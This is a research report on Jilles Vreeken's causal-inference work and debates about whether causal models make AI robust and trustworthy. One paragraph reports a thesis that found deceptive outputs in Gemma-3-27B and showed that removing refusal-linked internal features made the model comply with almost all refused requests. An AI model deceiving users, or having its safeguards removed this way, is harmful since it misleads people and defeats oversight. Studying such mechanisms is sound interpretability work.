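# Jilles Vreeken on why trustworthy and robust AI needs causal models

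## What Vreeken has said about causality and AI, and where

Jilles Vreeken is a computer scientist who works on causal inference, machine learning and data mining. He joined the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a German research centre near Saarbrücken, in 2018 and leads its Exploratory Data Analysis group. According to CISPA, he is also an honorary professor at Saarland University and has written more than 130 papers.

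In its undated profile *Jilles Vreeken*, the Helmholtz Association, the research organisation to which CISPA belongs, says that most AI systems predict from correlations and that even very powerful ones generally cannot tell a correlation from a causal relationship. The proposed remedy is to learn models of what causes what, in the hope that they will keep working when conditions change and that people will be able to understand them. Vreeken does not appear to have set out this whole argument in any public talk, interview or essay, so this report has to piece it together from lecture slides, teaching material, a short research statement and other people's descriptions of his work.

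### The basic concepts in one example

Ice cream sales and drownings rise and fall together, but neither causes the other. Hot weather leads more people to buy ice cream and swim in the sea. It is a confounder, a common cause that can make two variables correlate without any causal link between them. A correlational model predicts from statistical regularities in its training data and does not represent what causes what. It can predict drownings well from ice cream sales as long as nothing important changes.

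Some invented numbers show where it goes wrong. Suppose that in a month with a mean temperature of T degrees, a stretch of coast sells 20T thousand ice creams and draws 50T thousand bathers, and that one bather in a million drowns. With sales and bathers in thousands, and a noise term N for everything left out, this gives three equations:

- sales = 20T + N₁
- bathers = 50T + N₂
- drownings = bathers / 1,000 + N₃

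Together they form a structural causal model, a set of equations that each give one variable as a function of its direct causes and noise. Its causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here from temperature to sales, from temperature to bathers, and from bathers to drownings. Each equation describes a mechanism, the process that produces a variable from its direct causes.

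In a 30-degree month, ignoring noise, the coast sells 600,000 ice creams and 1.5 people drown. A correlational model fitted to such months will learn a rule of 2.5 drownings per million ice creams. If the council then bans ice cream, sales drop to zero whatever the weather and the model predicts no drownings, but 1.5 people still drown. The ban is an intervention, meaning that it sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. It also produces a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Some distribution shifts are harmless. In a 35-degree month, sales and drownings rise together, and the rule still correctly predicts 1.75 drownings. The rule fails when something changes the mechanism that determines sales.

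A model that predicts drownings from the number of bathers still works after the ban, because the ban doesn't change how bathing leads to drowning. This relies on what researchers call independent mechanisms, the assumption that one mechanism can change without changing the others or giving any information about them. It would fail if, for example, the council funded its lifeguards with a tax on ice cream. The ban would then make bathing more dangerous, and this model's predictions would be wrong too.

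The example starts with a known causal graph, but in practice somebody has to find it. Inferring the graph from data is called causal discovery, and most of Vreeken's causal research is on this problem. His group lists the work under causal inference, a term that in much of statistics means estimating the size of an effect.

### Vreeken's own words

The longest public statement in Vreeken's own words, and one of the oldest, is *Discovering Causation*, a set of lecture slides from June 2015 (Vreeken, 2015). In the slides, he explained causation as "wiggling". If X causes Y, then moving X will move Y, but moving Y will not move X. An analyst who has only recorded data cannot move either variable, and with two variables the data alone do not reveal the direction. The expressions p(x)p(y|x) and p(y)p(x|y) are two ways of writing the same joint distribution, so even a model that captured this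 distribution perfectly would not show whether X causes Y or Y causes X.

To solve this, Vreeken proposed measuring how much knowing one variable shortens the description of the other. Let K(X) be the length of the shortest computer program that outputs X, and K(Y|X) the length of the shortest program that outputs Y when given X. The method compares K(Y|X)/K(Y) with K(X|Y)/K(X) and infers that X causes Y if the first ratio is clearly smaller. Nobody can compute K exactly, so Vreeken approximated it with measures of entropy. On benchmark data, the method inferred sensible causal directions, such as from age to marital status and from education to income.

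Oddly, the ideal version of the rule always picks the more complex of two dependent objects as the cause. This follows from another identity in the slides, K(X) + K(Y|X) = K(Y) + K(X|Y), which holds up to a constant and makes the first ratio smaller exactly when K(X) is larger than K(Y). The inferred direction therefore depends on an assumption about what causes look like as well as on the data. Vreeken was open about the need for assumptions. He set hidden confounders aside "for the time being", and under the title "The Golden Rule" he quoted the computer scientist Judea Pearl as saying that no purely statistical method can establish a causal claim. The lecture does not discuss trustworthy AI.

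Vreeken's first-person research statement on CISPA's *Group Members* page is more recent. He writes there that he likes to answer questions such as "what is going on in my data?" and "what is going on in my model?" without making unjustified assumptions. He lists the search for "informative and ideally causal structures" in large collections of data among his current topics. The word "ideally" makes causal structure a preference, and he does not claim there that AI must be causal to be trustworthy.

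### How his institutions describe the work

Institutions make bolder claims when they speak for him. The Helmholtz sentence about powerful models is in the third person, and Helmholtz gives no test or citation for it. If the sentence is about what current AI systems can do, it may go out of date as they improve. It could also be about what anyone can learn from correlations alone. Read that way, it restates the point about joint distributions in the 2015 slides, and better systems will not change that. This second reading is safer, but it leaves open whether a system could get causal knowledge from elsewhere, for instance from experiments or from what people have written about causes.

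On *Exploratory Data Analysis*, its official page for the group, CISPA asks how to discover "inherently interpretable, robustly reliable, causal models" from observational data, which is data recorded without intervention. This is the most compact version of the programme. It lists the three qualities but leaves open whether being causal makes a model interpretable or reliable.

The group's website, CISPA's *Exploratory Data Analysis*, lists how to discover new insight, how to learn robust and interpretable models, and how to draw reliable causal conclusions as three separate questions. A news item there of 24 September 2026 explicitly connects robustness to causality. It announces TabOrder, a general-purpose model for data in tables by Sascha Xu and Sarah Mameche of the group, which learns a causal order and predicts only from causes, "making it robust under intervention". The item is unsigned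 and covers only one system and one kind of change, intervention.

The group's list of projects, CISPA's *Causal Inference*, has separate headings for robustness and interpretability. Several of the papers under them, such as those on errors in classifiers and on rules that explain neural networks, do not depend on a causal graph. Vreeken therefore probably does not think that only causal models can be robust or interpretable.

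### The lecture course

Topics in Algorithmic Data Analysis, an advanced course that Vreeken teaches at Saarland University, comes closest to a continuous public treatment of the subject. In 2022, three of its lectures covered causality, causal discovery and causal inference (CISPA, *Topics in Algorithmic Data Analysis SS'22*, 2022). The 2023 programme added a fourth, "Causal Insight" (CISPA, *Topics in Algorithmic Data Analysis SS'23*, 2023). The 2025 course again had three, on causal models, discovery and inference, and a later session had readings on changing mechanisms, selection bias and hidden confounders (CISPA, *Topics in Algorithmic Data Analysis 2025*, 2025). The reading lists rely on books by Pearl and by Bernhard Schölkopf, a German machine learning researcher.

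Vreeken streamed the lectures on Zoom and YouTube, but in 2022 and 2023 the recordings stayed online only until the end of the semester. The course materials require a password that students receive in the first lecture, but the assignment sheets are public. CISPA's *Assignment 2*, from May 2022, comes closer to the full argument than anything else on record. It has no author's name on it, though Vreeken was the lecturer and students sent him their reports.

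One of its four topics, "Invariant", concerns the standard assumption that all data points come from the same source in the same way. According to the sheet, this is unrealistic because different environments, such as regions, are likely to have different populations. A model trained in one environment is then unlikely to do well in another. Pooling the data does not help either, since a model that fits the pooled data may not fit any single environment.

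The ice cream example shows how this happens. If a second coast has the same weather and the same bathers, but higher prices halve ice cream sales, the right rule there is 5 drownings per million ice creams, against 2.5 on the first coast. A least-squares fit to equal amounts of data from both gives 3 per million. At 30 degrees, it predicts 1.8 drownings on the first coast and 0.9 on the second, but the true figure is 1.5 on each. Predicting from the number of bathers gives the right figure on both coasts.

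Students then had to compare two proposals for learning models that work in every environment, and explain the realistic circumstances in which these would fail. For a bonus, they could discuss a paper described on the sheet as containing "some very stern critique" of one of the proposals.

Another topic, "Insufficient", applies the same scepticism to causal discovery, whose methods have traditionally assumed that the analyst has measured every relevant common cause. The CISPA sheet calls this assumption "rather unrealistic" and adds that methods relying on it give spurious results when a hidden confounder exists. A 2021 sheet, CISPA's *Assignment 4*, had already introduced the theme in much the same words. In 2025 students also had to consider, in CISPA's *Assignment 3*, whether Globe, a causal discovery method Vreeken had developed with Osman Mian and Alexander Marx, was merely a late reinvention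 of earlier work.

### Statements by colleagues

The idea that causality lets machine learning models "predict responsibly" comes from a September 2022 CISPA podcast, *Causality in Machine Learning with Osman Ali Mian* (2022). The guest was Mian, then a doctoral student in Vreeken's group, not Vreeken himself. Mian also compared his research to programming a "wise person".

David Kaltenpoth, another doctoral student in the group, went further in the abstract of his defence talk, *Don't Confound Yourself* (Kaltenpoth, 2024). He wrote that machine learning captures statistical associations well but fails to uncover the mechanisms that generate them. A model may predict how patients will fare but not how they would fare under a new policy. Kaltenpoth gave two reasons. Hidden confounders create correlations that are not causal, and selection bias distorts which cases enter the data. He argued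 that more data or a more sophisticated predictor will not solve either problem, and that researchers need a formal framework for determining when they can expect to recover the causal graph. The wording is Kaltenpoth's, but Vreeken may well agree, since he sat on the committee that passed the thesis and has published with Kaltenpoth on both problems.

*Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2025), a paper from CISPA, makes a full argument for causality in trustworthy AI. It advocates causal methods for handling conflicts among fairness, privacy, robustness, accuracy and explainability. Schölkopf is a co-author, but Vreeken is not.

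### How strong the claim is

The record clearly supports the claim that causal models help to make AI trustworthy, which is very different from claiming that AI needs them or that they are enough. The TabOrder announcement states that they help in one system, and the 2022 assignment gives the reasoning behind the claim.

The claim that AI needs causal models is strongest for questions about actions. Records of ice cream sales and drownings cannot by themselves show what a ban on ice cream would do without added causal assumptions or an experiment. Kaltenpoth makes this kind of claim in his abstract, and the Helmholtz profile suggests it too. Vreeken has not made the further claim, in any public statement of his own, that robust prediction or good explanation requires a causal model.

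Nothing on record shows Vreeken claiming that causal models are enough for trustworthy and robust AI, and his course material counts against that reading. He asks students to find the realistic cases in which causal methods fail, and he regards one of the methods' traditional assumptions as unrealistic.

Vreeken has said very little about fairness. The European research network ELLIS, of which he is a fellow, lists "Interpretability & Fairness" among his areas in its profile, *Jilles Vreeken*, without further comment. The 2022 assignment sheet has one topic on discrimination, in which students read about a causal approach to the problem and say where it could go wrong, but the approach is not presented as one that works.

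In his public statements, Vreeken does not discuss wider AI risks such as misuse or loss of human control. His group's closest work on these risks is a bachelor's thesis by Teodora Kamova, which CISPA reported in August 2026. Kamova looked for combinations of internal features that accompany failures in Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, and then removed them to see whether the behaviour changed. Removing the patterns linked to deception restored the truthful answer in up to 55% of deceptive outputs. Removing those linked to refusal made the model comply with almost all the requests it had refused. These removals are interventions in the sense defined above, made inside a model trained on correlations.

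## How Vreeken's position compares with Pearl's and Schölkopf's

Judea Pearl, Bernhard Schölkopf and Vreeken all work with structural causal models and hold that correlations alone do not determine what an action will do. They differ mainly on where the causal model comes from. For Pearl, people usually supply the causal graph and use data to estimate the size of the effects. Schölkopf wants machines to learn both the variables and the mechanisms from raw data such as images. Vreeken starts from variables already measured and looks for the graph that compresses the data best.

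### Pearl's ladder of causation

In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2019), Pearl sorts questions into three levels. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) credits the hierarchy's usual name, the ladder of causation, to *The Book of Why* (2018) by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie. On the coast from the ice cream example, the levels look like this:

- Association, written P(y|x): how many drownings should we expect in a month with high ice cream sales?
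- Intervention, written P(y|do(x)), where "do" means setting x from outside: how many people would drown if the council banned ice cream?
- Counterfactual, written P(yₓ|x′,y′): given what happened last July, how many would have drowned if the council had closed half the beach?

The last kind of question needs the equations as well as the graph. Suppose two people drowned in a 30-degree month. The model predicts 1.5 drownings, so the noise term must have been 0.5. If the council had kept half the bathers away that month, there would have been 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 drownings according to the model. For a future 30-degree month with half the bathers, the model predicts 0.75, because nobody knows that month's noise in advance.

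Pearl argues that information from a lower level cannot answer questions from a higher one. Sales records do not show what will happen if a shop doubles its price, since customers may not react as they did to earlier rises. An experiment can show this, but not how patients who took a drug would have fared without it. Neither more data of the same kind nor a cleverer training objective will help. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, is slightly more cautious and says the lower levels "virtually" underdetermine the higher ones.

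This limit applies to machines that learn only by passive observation. Pearl notes that children learn the effects of interventions by playing with things. He also exempts prediction, diagnosis and recognition, where interventions and counterfactuals matter less.

Pearl answers causal questions by combining data with assumptions drawn as a graph. In one of his examples, gender affects both who takes a drug and who recovers. The graph yields a formula for the recovery rate if everyone took the drug. The formula averages the recovery rates of male and female drug-takers, weighted by each gender's share of the population. With invented numbers, if 60% of the men and 80% of the women who take the drug recover, and half the population is male, the formula gives 70%. If three quarters of the drug-takers were men, the raw recovery rate among drug-takers would be 65%.

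This particular graph cannot be tested against the data, because it has an arrow between every pair of variables and so rules out no pattern of correlations. If age also affects both drug use and recovery, 70% may be wrong, and the records will not show the error. Pearl accepts that the conclusions are only as good as the assumed structure. The advantage is that the assumptions are explicit, so a doctor can dispute them, and that the theory identifies questions that cannot be answered from the assumptions and data.

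Pearl makes much stronger claims for causality than Vreeken. He calls understanding cause and effect "necessary (though not sufficient)" for human-level intelligence. In a preprint of the article, *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he wrote that robustness requires a causal model of the environment. In the published version, he limits this claim to robustness "in its broadest form". Vreeken's phrase "ideally causal structures" does not commit him to either version.

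### Schölkopf and the problem of raw data

Pearl's method requires someone who knows what the variables are. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, point out that most research on causality also requires known variables, whereas a camera provides only pixels. In one of their examples, a finger moves and an object falls as a result. Many pixels change, but a description using the positions of the finger and the object changes little.

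They treat the image as a function of a few hidden causal variables, X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ), and try to recover those variables. A neural network compresses the image into a short code, a set of causal equations links the parts of the code, and a second network rebuilds the image. Rebuilding the image accurately is not enough to identify the hidden variables, because infinitely many choices of them fit equally well if all the images come from one unchanging distribution.

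Schölkopf and his co-authors choose among them using independent mechanisms and what they call the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. The right variables should therefore make changes look local, as the positions do, unlike the pixels. They acknowledge that this is a research programme, with no consensus on which aspects of data reveal causal relations and often no algorithms that scale.

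If the programme succeeds, it will work on data that Vreeken's methods for tables cannot handle. His approach assumes that someone has already chosen which variables to measure, and as Schölkopf and colleagues observe, that choice draws on a lot of human knowledge. A table has a column headed "bathers", for example, because someone thought that bathers mattered. Starting from such variables makes Vreeken's results readable, since every arrow connects two quantities with known meanings. The two programmes may also converge. When Praharsh Nanavati joined Vreeken's group as a doctoral student in September 2025, CISPA said that Nanavati was likely to start with causal representation learning.

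### The direction problem

Much of causal discovery works by testing which variables become independent once others are known. These tests often can't determine the direction of some arrows in the causal graph. For example, the chain temperature → bathers → drownings implies that temperature gives no further information about drownings once the number of bathers is known. The reversed chain, drownings → bathers → temperature, implies the same. Two such graphs belong to the same Markov equivalence class, which means that independence tests can't tell them apart. When there are only two variables and they depend on each other, the tests can't determine the direction of the arrow between them.

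Sometimes no method can tell which of two variables causes the other, even with unlimited observational data. Let X have variance 1, and let Y = X + noise, where the noise has variance 1 and is independent of X. Y then has variance 2. If X and the noise are both Gaussian, the equation X = 0.5Y + noise gives exactly the same joint distribution, where this noise has variance 0.5 and is independent of Y.

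In other cases, Vreeken gets around the problem with an approach derived from Schölkopf's work. In 2010 Dominik Janzing and Schölkopf proposed the algorithmic Markov condition, under which the length of the shortest description of all the data equals the sum of the lengths of the shortest descriptions of each variable given its direct causes. CISPA says Globe, which finds fully directed graphs, is based on this condition.

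The condition alone does not determine the causal direction, because the program lengths K from the 2015 slides add up to the same total both ways. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore added an assumption about distributions. If X causes Y, the distribution of X and the mechanism that turns X into Y should share no information, so describing them separately should take no more length than describing them together. K(P_X) + K(P_Y|X) should then be no larger than K(P_Y) + K(P_X|Y), again up to a constant.

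To apply this rule to samples, analysts use minimum description length (MDL), which replaces "all programs" with a class of models that a computer can search. Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, set out the procedure, which goes as follows:

1. Choose a class of models, for example smooth curves with added noise.
2. For X → Y, find the models that minimise L(X) + L(Y|X). Each L counts the bits needed to describe a model plus the bits needed to describe the data with its help.
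3. For Y → X, minimise L(Y) + L(X|Y) in the same way.
4. Infer the direction with the smaller total, and make no decision if the totals are equal.

An invented example shows where the difference comes from. X is a whole number from 0 to 3, all equally likely, and Y is X plus 0 or 1, decided by a coin toss. Describing X takes 2 bits, and describing Y given X takes 1. In the other direction, describing Y takes 2.25 bits on average, and describing X given Y takes 0.75. Describing a pair therefore takes 3 bits in either direction, but the models differ in length. From X to Y, the model only has to state that X is uniform and that Y adds 0 or 1 with equal probability. From Y to X, it has to state that 0 and 4 are each half as likely as each of 1, 2 and 3, and that X is certain when Y is 0 or 4 but has two possible values otherwise. This model is longer, so X → Y has the shorter total description.

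For the Gaussian pair, the method correctly favors neither direction. Leaving aside a constant for measurement precision, X takes about 2.05 bits to describe, and so does Y given X. In the other direction, Y takes 2.55 bits and X given Y takes 1.55. Both directions total 4.09 bits, and both models are equally simple. *Structural Agnostic Modeling* (2018) reports the same tie for large samples.

The inference assumes that there are no causal loops or hidden confounders, that all observations come independently from one distribution, and that the mechanisms share no information. The model class must also suit the data, since a poor choice can make the wrong direction look simpler. Marx and Vreeken proved that, if the models include the true distributions, the two-part comparison agrees on average with Janzing and Schölkopf's. This justifies using MDL for anyone who accepts their assumption,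 but it does not show that real causes and mechanisms satisfy it.

### Orienting arrows with several environments

Data from more than one environment can favor one causal direction even in the Gaussian case. Suppose X has variance 4 instead of 1 in a second environment. The rule Y = X + noise of variance 1 still holds, but the backward rule changes from X = 0.5Y + noise of variance 0.5 to X = 0.8Y + noise of variance 0.8. If Y were the cause, its distribution and the mechanism from Y to X would both have to change at once. That could happen by chance in one new environment, but it is implausible that it would happen repeatedly.

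Pearl also saw the value of such data. Schölkopf and colleagues quote him as saying that causal discovery may work best "in longitudinal studies conducted under slightly varying conditions".

LINC, which Mameche, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2023) introduced in *Learning Causal Models under Independent Changes*, combines this idea with MDL. For each variable and each candidate set of causes, it uses Gaussian processes to fit flexible curves and groups the environments that seem to share a mechanism. It then selects the graph and grouping with the shortest total description. An earlier method by Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf selects the graph under which the fewest mechanisms change. Counting changes does not help when none or all of the mechanisms change, and LINC is designed to handle both cases.

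In the main simulation, Mameche and her co-authors generated random graphs of six variables in five environments, with 500 samples per environment and two changed mechanisms in each. Every method started from the correct Markov equivalence class and only had to orient the remaining arrows. LINC did better than its competitors, especially with few environments. With enough environments, variables and changes, the two methods that count changes also found all the directions.

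The test on real data used measurements of eleven proteins and other molecules in human immune cells, taken under several experimental conditions. LINC again started from the correct class, and the researchers did not tell it which molecules each experiment had targeted. It oriented 14 of 17 arrows (82%) as the biological literature does, against 12 for its closest rival, the method by Perry and colleagues. The paper reports an F1 score of 0.90 for LINC, which combines the share of reported arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found. That score is consistent with counting a reversed arrow as a false alarm but not also as a missed arrow.

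LINC is proven to find the true graph, but only under demanding conditions. All environments must share one graph, there must be no hidden confounders, noise must be added to each mechanism's output, and mechanisms must change independently of one another. Even then, the guarantee holds only as the number of environments grows without limit. A second theorem gives a bound for finite numbers of environments, which starts to apply at 81 environments if the rarest version of a mechanism occurs in one environment in five. The simulations show that LINC can work with far fewer, but neither theorem guarantees this.

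### Hidden confounders and selection bias

Vreeken's assignment sheets say it is unrealistic to assume that analysts have measured every common cause. His group has since developed methods that use changes between environments to check this assumption. Mameche, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth, in *Identifying Confounding from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2024), looked for variables whose mechanisms seem to change together, which suggests that they share a hidden confounder. Their successor method, StruBi, also looks for selection bias. Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth present it in *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026), which was accepted at the NeurIPS machine learning conference.

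The standard example of selection bias is a survey of damage to fighter planes that includes only those that returned. StruBi distinguishes selection bias from confounding by how far a change spreads. When a hidden confounder changes, the mechanisms of the variables it directly affects seem to change. When the selection rule changes, the apparent change extends to the variables that selection depends on and all their direct and indirect causes.

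StruBi takes a causal graph as input and tests whether each variable's mechanism differs between each pair of environments. It groups variables whose changes tend to coincide, then divides the number of variables in the group by the number after adding all their measured causes. If the ratio is at least 0.6, StruBi reports selection bias, and otherwise confounding. According to Nanavati and colleagues, StruBi clearly outperformed five other methods on simulated data, and it worked about as well with a learned graph as with the true one.

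The ratio can mislead in small graphs. Suppose nobody measured temperature in the ice cream example. A hot year would change both sales and the number of bathers. Neither has a measured cause, so the ratio would be 2/2 = 1 and StruBi would report selection bias, when the true explanation is a hidden confounder, temperature. Nanavati and his co-authors acknowledge such cases but show that in large random graphs a confounder is very unlikely to produce a ratio of 1. Their theory also assumes that each group has a single hidden variable behind it and that changes are rare and independent.

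Others are extending MDL to hidden confounders without using several environments. *LNML-based Causal Discovery with Latent Confounders* (2026) compares four candidate explanations for each pair of variables. Kaltenpoth and Vreeken had earlier discussed the danger that an invented confounder can copy X and so fit the data perfectly. The new score penalizes the complexity of the explanation, which prevents such a copy from getting the best score.

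### Whether simulated benchmarks give the answer away

Researchers seldom know the true causal graph of real data, so they test most methods on simulations. Alexander Reisach and colleagues warned in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) that the variances in such data can reveal the causal order. In the Gaussian pair, X has variance 1 and Y has variance 2, so a program that always names the variable with the smaller variance as the cause gets the right answer without any information about the mechanism. Recording Y in large enough units would bring its variance below X's, and the program would then wrongly name Y as the cause.

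Rescaling every variable to variance 1 does not remove every clue. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) warns that correlations between variables also carry exploitable patterns. If the example continues as a chain in which each variable equals the one before plus noise of variance 1, the correlations between neighbours rise along the chain, from 0.71 to 0.82 to 0.87, and rescaling does not change them.

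The objection matters for LINC because LINC outperformed its rivals even in simulations where nothing changed between environments. Its creators attribute this to the asymmetry that added noise creates between cause and effect, which is a legitimate clue, but differences in scale could also have helped. The immune-cell data are a better answer to the objection than any simulation because they are not simulated, but 17 arrows from one biological system are not much evidence.

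### Language models and causal reasoning

Pearl's ladder also helps in judging the Helmholtz Association's statement that even very powerful AI models generally cannot tell correlation from causation. One test is the Corr2Cause benchmark, in which a model reads a description of which variables are correlated and which are independent, then decides whether a causal claim follows. For instance, if A and B are independent but both correlate with C, and there are no hidden confounders, A and B must both cause C.

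Early results supported the statement. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) recounts that GPT-4 had an F1 score of 29 out of 100, against 20 for random guessing. A smaller model trained on the task reached 95 but fell to 55 when the examples were reworded, so it had mostly learned surface patterns.

Newer models did far better. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar gave OpenAI's o3-mini a single prompt that listed the steps of a standard causal discovery algorithm, and it scored 66. When they split the steps into four prompts and passed the result of each to the next, it scored 84. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are weak evidence of the current limit. The Helmholtz statement is already too sweeping as a claim about what AI systems can do.

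o3-mini's result does not refute Pearl's argument, because the model did not climb the ladder from data alone. The benchmark supplied the independences and assumptions, the prompts supplied the method, and o3-mini reasoned correctly from them. Language models can also draw on text in which people report experiments and explain causes, which is information from the higher levels of the ladder.

Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues (2025), in *From Guess2Graph*, cite evidence that language models can recall known causal relations but sometimes produce impossible graphs, change their answers when the wording changes slightly, and do worse in unfamiliar fields. The researchers therefore use a model's guesses only to set the order in which an algorithm runs its statistical tests. The tests still determine which links remain, so with enough data even bad guesses do not lead to a wrong graph. Accurate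 guesses improved performance by up to 30%, and it still improved when the guesses came from language models.

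## Whether causal models make predictions hold up when data change

A causal graph does not by itself make predictions more reliable. That takes a further argument, which Vreeken has not written out in his own words. The reconstruction below draws on a paper he co-wrote and on other researchers' versions of the argument:

1. Data change because something has altered the mechanisms behind some of the variables.
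2. If mechanisms are independent, the target's own mechanism can stay the same while others change.
3. A predictor that uses all of the target's direct causes, and nothing else, relies only on the target's own mechanism.
4. Such a predictor therefore keeps working as long as that mechanism stays fixed, however much the other variables change.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, state when a causal predictor is guaranteed to have the smallest worst-case error. The features must include every direct cause of the target, and new environments must differ from the old one only through interventions on the features. The causal predictor is then the f that minimises max E_Q[loss(Y, f)], where the maximum runs over every environment Q that such interventions can produce. Because these interventions can be arbitrarily large, another predictor may still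 do better in all the environments where a predictor is actually used.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how severe a patient's illness is (Y). Its records contain an exposure that causes the illness (X) and a lab test that responds to it (Z). All variables are Gaussian with mean zero, and the noise terms are independent:

- X has variance 1
- Y = X + noise of variance 1
- Z = Y + noise of variance 0.25

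Because the test is precise, the best predictor of Y is 0.2X + 0.8Z, with a mean squared error of 0.2. The causal predictor is X alone, with an error of 1. The table shows the errors of both predictors if something changes after training. The last column gives the lowest error achievable by adapting the predictor to the new conditions.

| What changes | Error of 0.2X + 0.8Z | Error of X alone | Lowest possible error |
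|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| X's variance rises to any level | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Z's noise rises to variance 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Z's noise rises to variance 4 | 2.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Z's response reverses: Z = −Y + noise | 5.96 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Y's mechanism changes: Y = −X + noise | 0.36 | 5 | 0.2 |

The argument is sound but limited. As long as Y's mechanism stays fixed, the causal predictor's error stays at 1, while the other predictor's error can grow without limit. In exchange for this protection, the hospital accepts an error five times as high in normal conditions. It benefits only if the lab test starts to behave very differently, for example if its noise grows to more than six times its original variance or its response reverses. If only the exposures become more varied, the hospital gets no benefit in return for the higher error.

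The last row is the more serious problem, and it is realistic. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) notes that revised treatment protocols can change how patients' features relate to their outcomes. If the most exposed patients start to receive a very effective treatment, high exposure may go with mild illness. The causal predictor then fails badly, but the other predictor stays accurate because it uses the lab test, which still responds to the illness. Data from a single hospital cannot show which of these changes will occur.

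### TabOrder

Much of the group's research on changing data, including LINC, uses the changes to find causes. Xu, Mameche and Vreeken (2026), in *Learning Causal Orderings for In-Context Tabular Prediction*, go the other way and use causal structure to cope with change. Their model, TabOrder, belongs to a family of neural networks that take a whole table as input and predict its missing cells without retraining. TabPFN, a leading model of this kind, uses any column that helps. TabOrder works as follows:

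1. One network reads the table and gives each column a score, which sets its place in the order.
2. A second network predicts each missing cell from the columns earlier in the order.
3. Training hides 20% of the cells and adjusts both networks together, so that they give the hidden values as high a probability as possible.

The researchers trained TabOrder on 100,000 simulated tables, each with 5 to 10 variables, and never showed it a true causal graph. It can still learn a causal order when effects are smooth, nonlinear functions of their causes plus independent noise, because a wrong order then leaves more variation unexplained. The hospital example does not meet this condition because its equations are linear. As with the earlier Gaussian pair, complete data provide no basis for putting the illness before the lab test.

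To test robustness, Xu and colleagues simulated a nonlinear version of the chain X → Y → Z and had each model predict Y. They then changed the mechanism of Z in half of the test cases. TabPFN and XGBoost, a widely used method that combines decision trees, did well on unchanged data and clearly worse after the change, while TabOrder stayed reasonably accurate. According to the argument, a causal predictor should withstand this kind of change. They did not change the mechanism of Y.

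The researchers tested other abilities on real data. With the immune-cell measurements that LINC also used, TabOrder found an order closer to the known biology than any competing method. On 56 standard datasets, it filled in missing values better than competing methods when at least 30% were missing in the regression datasets or at least 40% in the classification datasets. HyperImpute, an existing method, did better when fewer were missing. These datasets came with random splits into training and test data, so the results provide little evidence about distribution shift.

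CISPA's description of TabOrder as predicting "only from causes" is also too strong. The model uses every column earlier in the order, and some of those may not be causes. In the ice cream example, sales can come before drownings in a valid causal order. This does no harm if the table includes the number of bathers, because sales then add no information. If the table includes neither bathers nor temperature, TabOrder could predict drownings from sales, and its predictions would be wrong after a ban on ice cream. The theory behind the model rules this out by assuming there are no hidden confounders.

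### Tests on real data

Nastl and Hardt tested the argument much more broadly, on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several environments. They consulted published research and a medical practitioner to sort the features by causal role. In the diabetes task, where the environments were racial groups, they labelled four of the 25 features as clearly causal: education, sex, marital status and former smoking. A wider set of 17 "arguably causal" features also included obesity and diet. Six features, including high blood pressure, were probably effects of diabetes.

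Models that used all the features had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, in both old and new environments in all 16 tasks. They also tended to lose less accuracy when the environment changed. Models that used only the clearly causal features lost less in just one task, predicting deaths in hospital, and only because the model predicted the most common outcome for nearly everyone.

This is partly because the causal sets were small. For hospital deaths, Nastl and Hardt labelled only five of 7,491 features as clearly causal, and in seven tasks, models using only the clearly causal features did little more than predict the most common outcome. But the wider causal sets did not beat the full sets of features either. In all five tasks with features that were probably effects of the target, adding those features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new environments. The lab test in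 the hospital example helps in the same way as long as it stays reliable.

Nastl and Hardt also tested specialised causal methods such as invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a representation of the features that supports the same predictor in every training environment. In the eight tasks with enough environments to try such methods, none improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. The PC algorithm, a classic causal discovery method based on independence tests, found direct causes in only four of 14 tasks, and in one of those four it listed weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment. Nastl and Hardt did not test Vreeken's own discovery methods, and TabOrder did not yet exist.

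They do not dispute the theory, but they doubt that its conditions hold in data of this kind. They argue that supporters of causal methods should produce real datasets on which the methods succeed, and they name predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals and predicting hospital deaths after a change of clinical information system as promising candidates.

### The reply

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks in which the causal features had performed worst. Many of the features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income prediction task, were among those whose relationship with the target changed most between environments. Many non-causal features had stable relationships with the target. Since a true causal mechanism should be stable, Machlanski and colleagues concluded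 that the labels were wrong or that there were hidden confounders.

They supported this with a simulation in which y = ax + s(b·r) + noise, where x is the causal feature and r stands for several features they call non-causal. In training, s was 1. The model with all the features predicted better when s stayed at 1, and the model with only x predicted better when s switched to −1. If the noise has variance 1, x and r are independent, and b·r has variance V, the switch raises the mean squared error of the model with all the features from 1 to 1 + 4V, while the error of the model with only x stays at 1 + V.

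However, the simulation is a poor model of the causal argument. If we read it as a structural equation, r is a direct cause of y, and the switch changes y's mechanism. The simulation shows that dropping a feature helps if its relationship with the target reverses, which is true whether or not the feature is a cause.

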